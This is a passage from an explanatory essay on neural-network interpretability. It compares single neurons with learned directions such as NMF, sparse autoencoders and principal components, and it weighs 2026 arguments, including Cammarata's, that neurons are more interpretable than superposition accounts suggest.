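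The average was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 256 neurons, a direction that weighted 100 neurons equally and ignored the rest would score 0.40, and one that did the same with 86 neurons would score 0.45. The averages suggest that the directions people found easier are spread over many neurons, which agrees with Net2Vec's results. They don't show how many neurons a concept needs, because real weights are uneven and some of the smaller ones may contribute nothing useful.

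People did about equally well on neurons from ResNet50 and VGG16, but better on ResNet50's directions than on VGG16's. The automatic measure from 2024, which covers only neurons, had scored VGG16 slightly higher, at 89.3% to 87.4%. Comparing networks only by their neurons can therefore make a network that spreads its concepts across more neurons seem harder to understand than it is.

Colin and colleagues think ResNet50's lower score may be a sign of more superposition. But rotated features would also lower the score, so the lower score doesn't show which explanation is correct.

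*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a similar result for AlexNet, comparing its neurons with simpler directions, the principal components. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying at right angles to the earlier ones. The neurons accounted for the network's behaviour less completely than the components did, and people found them harder to understand. There are never more principal components than neurons, so the components' advantage is not evidence of superposition.

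This is compatible with Bau and colleagues' experiment, also on AlexNet, in which rotating a layer removed most of its concept detectors, because their rotations were random. Neurons seem to match concepts better than random directions do but worse than directions fitted to the activations, as one would expect if concepts tend to lie near single neurons without lining up with them exactly.

### Objections to sparse autoencoders

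Colin and colleagues tested directions from NMF rather than an SAE, so their results don't necessarily apply to SAE directions. They chose NMF partly because an SAE's directions can have negative entries. Activations in the networks they studied are never negative, so some SAE directions may point to values the activations can't take. They also considered SAEs less stable, because the directions an SAE learns depend heavily on its training settings.

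SAEs also have reconstruction error, meaning that they never reproduce the activations perfectly, and the part they miss may matter to the network. In the comparison with DUNE, for example, six of seven SAEs lowered the accuracy of a vision transformer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that researchers can't interpret this missing part, whereas neurons leave nothing out.

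Arora and colleagues also mention splitting and absorption, two ways in which learned features can misrepresent a concept. In splitting, the single dog feature of a small SAE might become separate features for huskies, poodles and other breeds in a larger one. In absorption, the dog feature remains but stops firing for huskies because the husky feature already accounts for them, so interpreting it as "dog" would be wrong for huskies.

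The number of features an SAE learns is an unreliable count of concepts, because the SAE may split one concept into several features. For example, an SAE that learns 4,000 features from a layer of 500 neurons may have split only a few hundred concepts. The number of NMF directions is also unreliable as a count, because Colin and colleagues decided in advance to learn ten for each neuron.

### The renewed case for neurons

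Several studies from 2026 support using neurons as the units of study, mostly with evidence from language models. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B match verbs to subjects, as in "the parents are". About 200 neurons were enough for almost all of the effect, and the sets were as small as those built from SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they measured the layer's output, where the neurons are already mixed together. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a report from the AI company Goodfire, found that most neurons in another language model had a single role or one dominant role, though they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts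 to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron with unrelated triggers may still have one effect. For example, one neuron adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel.

Nick Cammarata, who also works at Goodfire, extends the argument to image classifiers. He co-wrote the 2020 essay that introduced the neuron for cat faces and car fronts, but withdrew that interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. He now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes suppress it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face.

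The dobermann is useful evidence because a neuron for animal faces should respond to it, while one for pointed shapes wouldn't have to. But the new label must also account for the furry legs that Olah and colleagues found also activate the neuron, and "V-shaped" could describe almost anything if defined loosely enough. Plain drawings of V shapes, with no cats or cars, would be a better test. If the neuron fired in proportion to how pointed the shapes were, it would be similar to Mu and Andreas's rail detector, whose labels only looked unrelated.

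Cammarata also rejects the standard reading of the car circuit, in which InceptionV1 passes a car signal to neurons that mainly detect dogs. He and Olah had assumed that later neurons recovered the car from the combination. He now writes that "nothing reads that combination", and that he knows of no second published circuit of this kind. *I Can See Everything*, thezvi's commentary on the essay, quotes his description of more than a hundred InceptionV1 neurons that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. If the "dog" neurons are of this type, they would respond to cars and dogs for the same reason. This weakens what had been the best example of superposition in an image classifier, although it doesn't show that superposition is absent elsewhere.

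His strongest claim is based on retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but he reports that 99% to 100% were after he changed the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, while the larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. Superposition would predict that smaller networks put more unrelated concepts on the same neuron.

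The 2023 human tests fit poorly with part of this account. Cammarata attributes the improvement to changes that help deep layers learn, and newer networks presumably have many of these changes. Yet Zimmermann and colleagues found no newer network that was easier to understand than the original InceptionV1. The two results may be compatible, since Cammarata's most striking figure is for the last layer and the test participants saw only a few pictures. Alternatively, he may accept looser descriptions than participants would need to do well in the tests.

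Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK. The share of neurons that researchers call interpretable depends on their tools and standards. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. He now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports.

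Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and has put the retrained InceptionV1 online for others to browse. Colin and colleagues' matched task would be a good way to test the hypothesis. Participants could judge neurons and learned directions from both the original and retrained networks, without knowing which was which. If Cammarata is right, people should do much better on the retrained network's neurons than on the original's, and learned directions should have little or no advantage over the retrained network's neurons.
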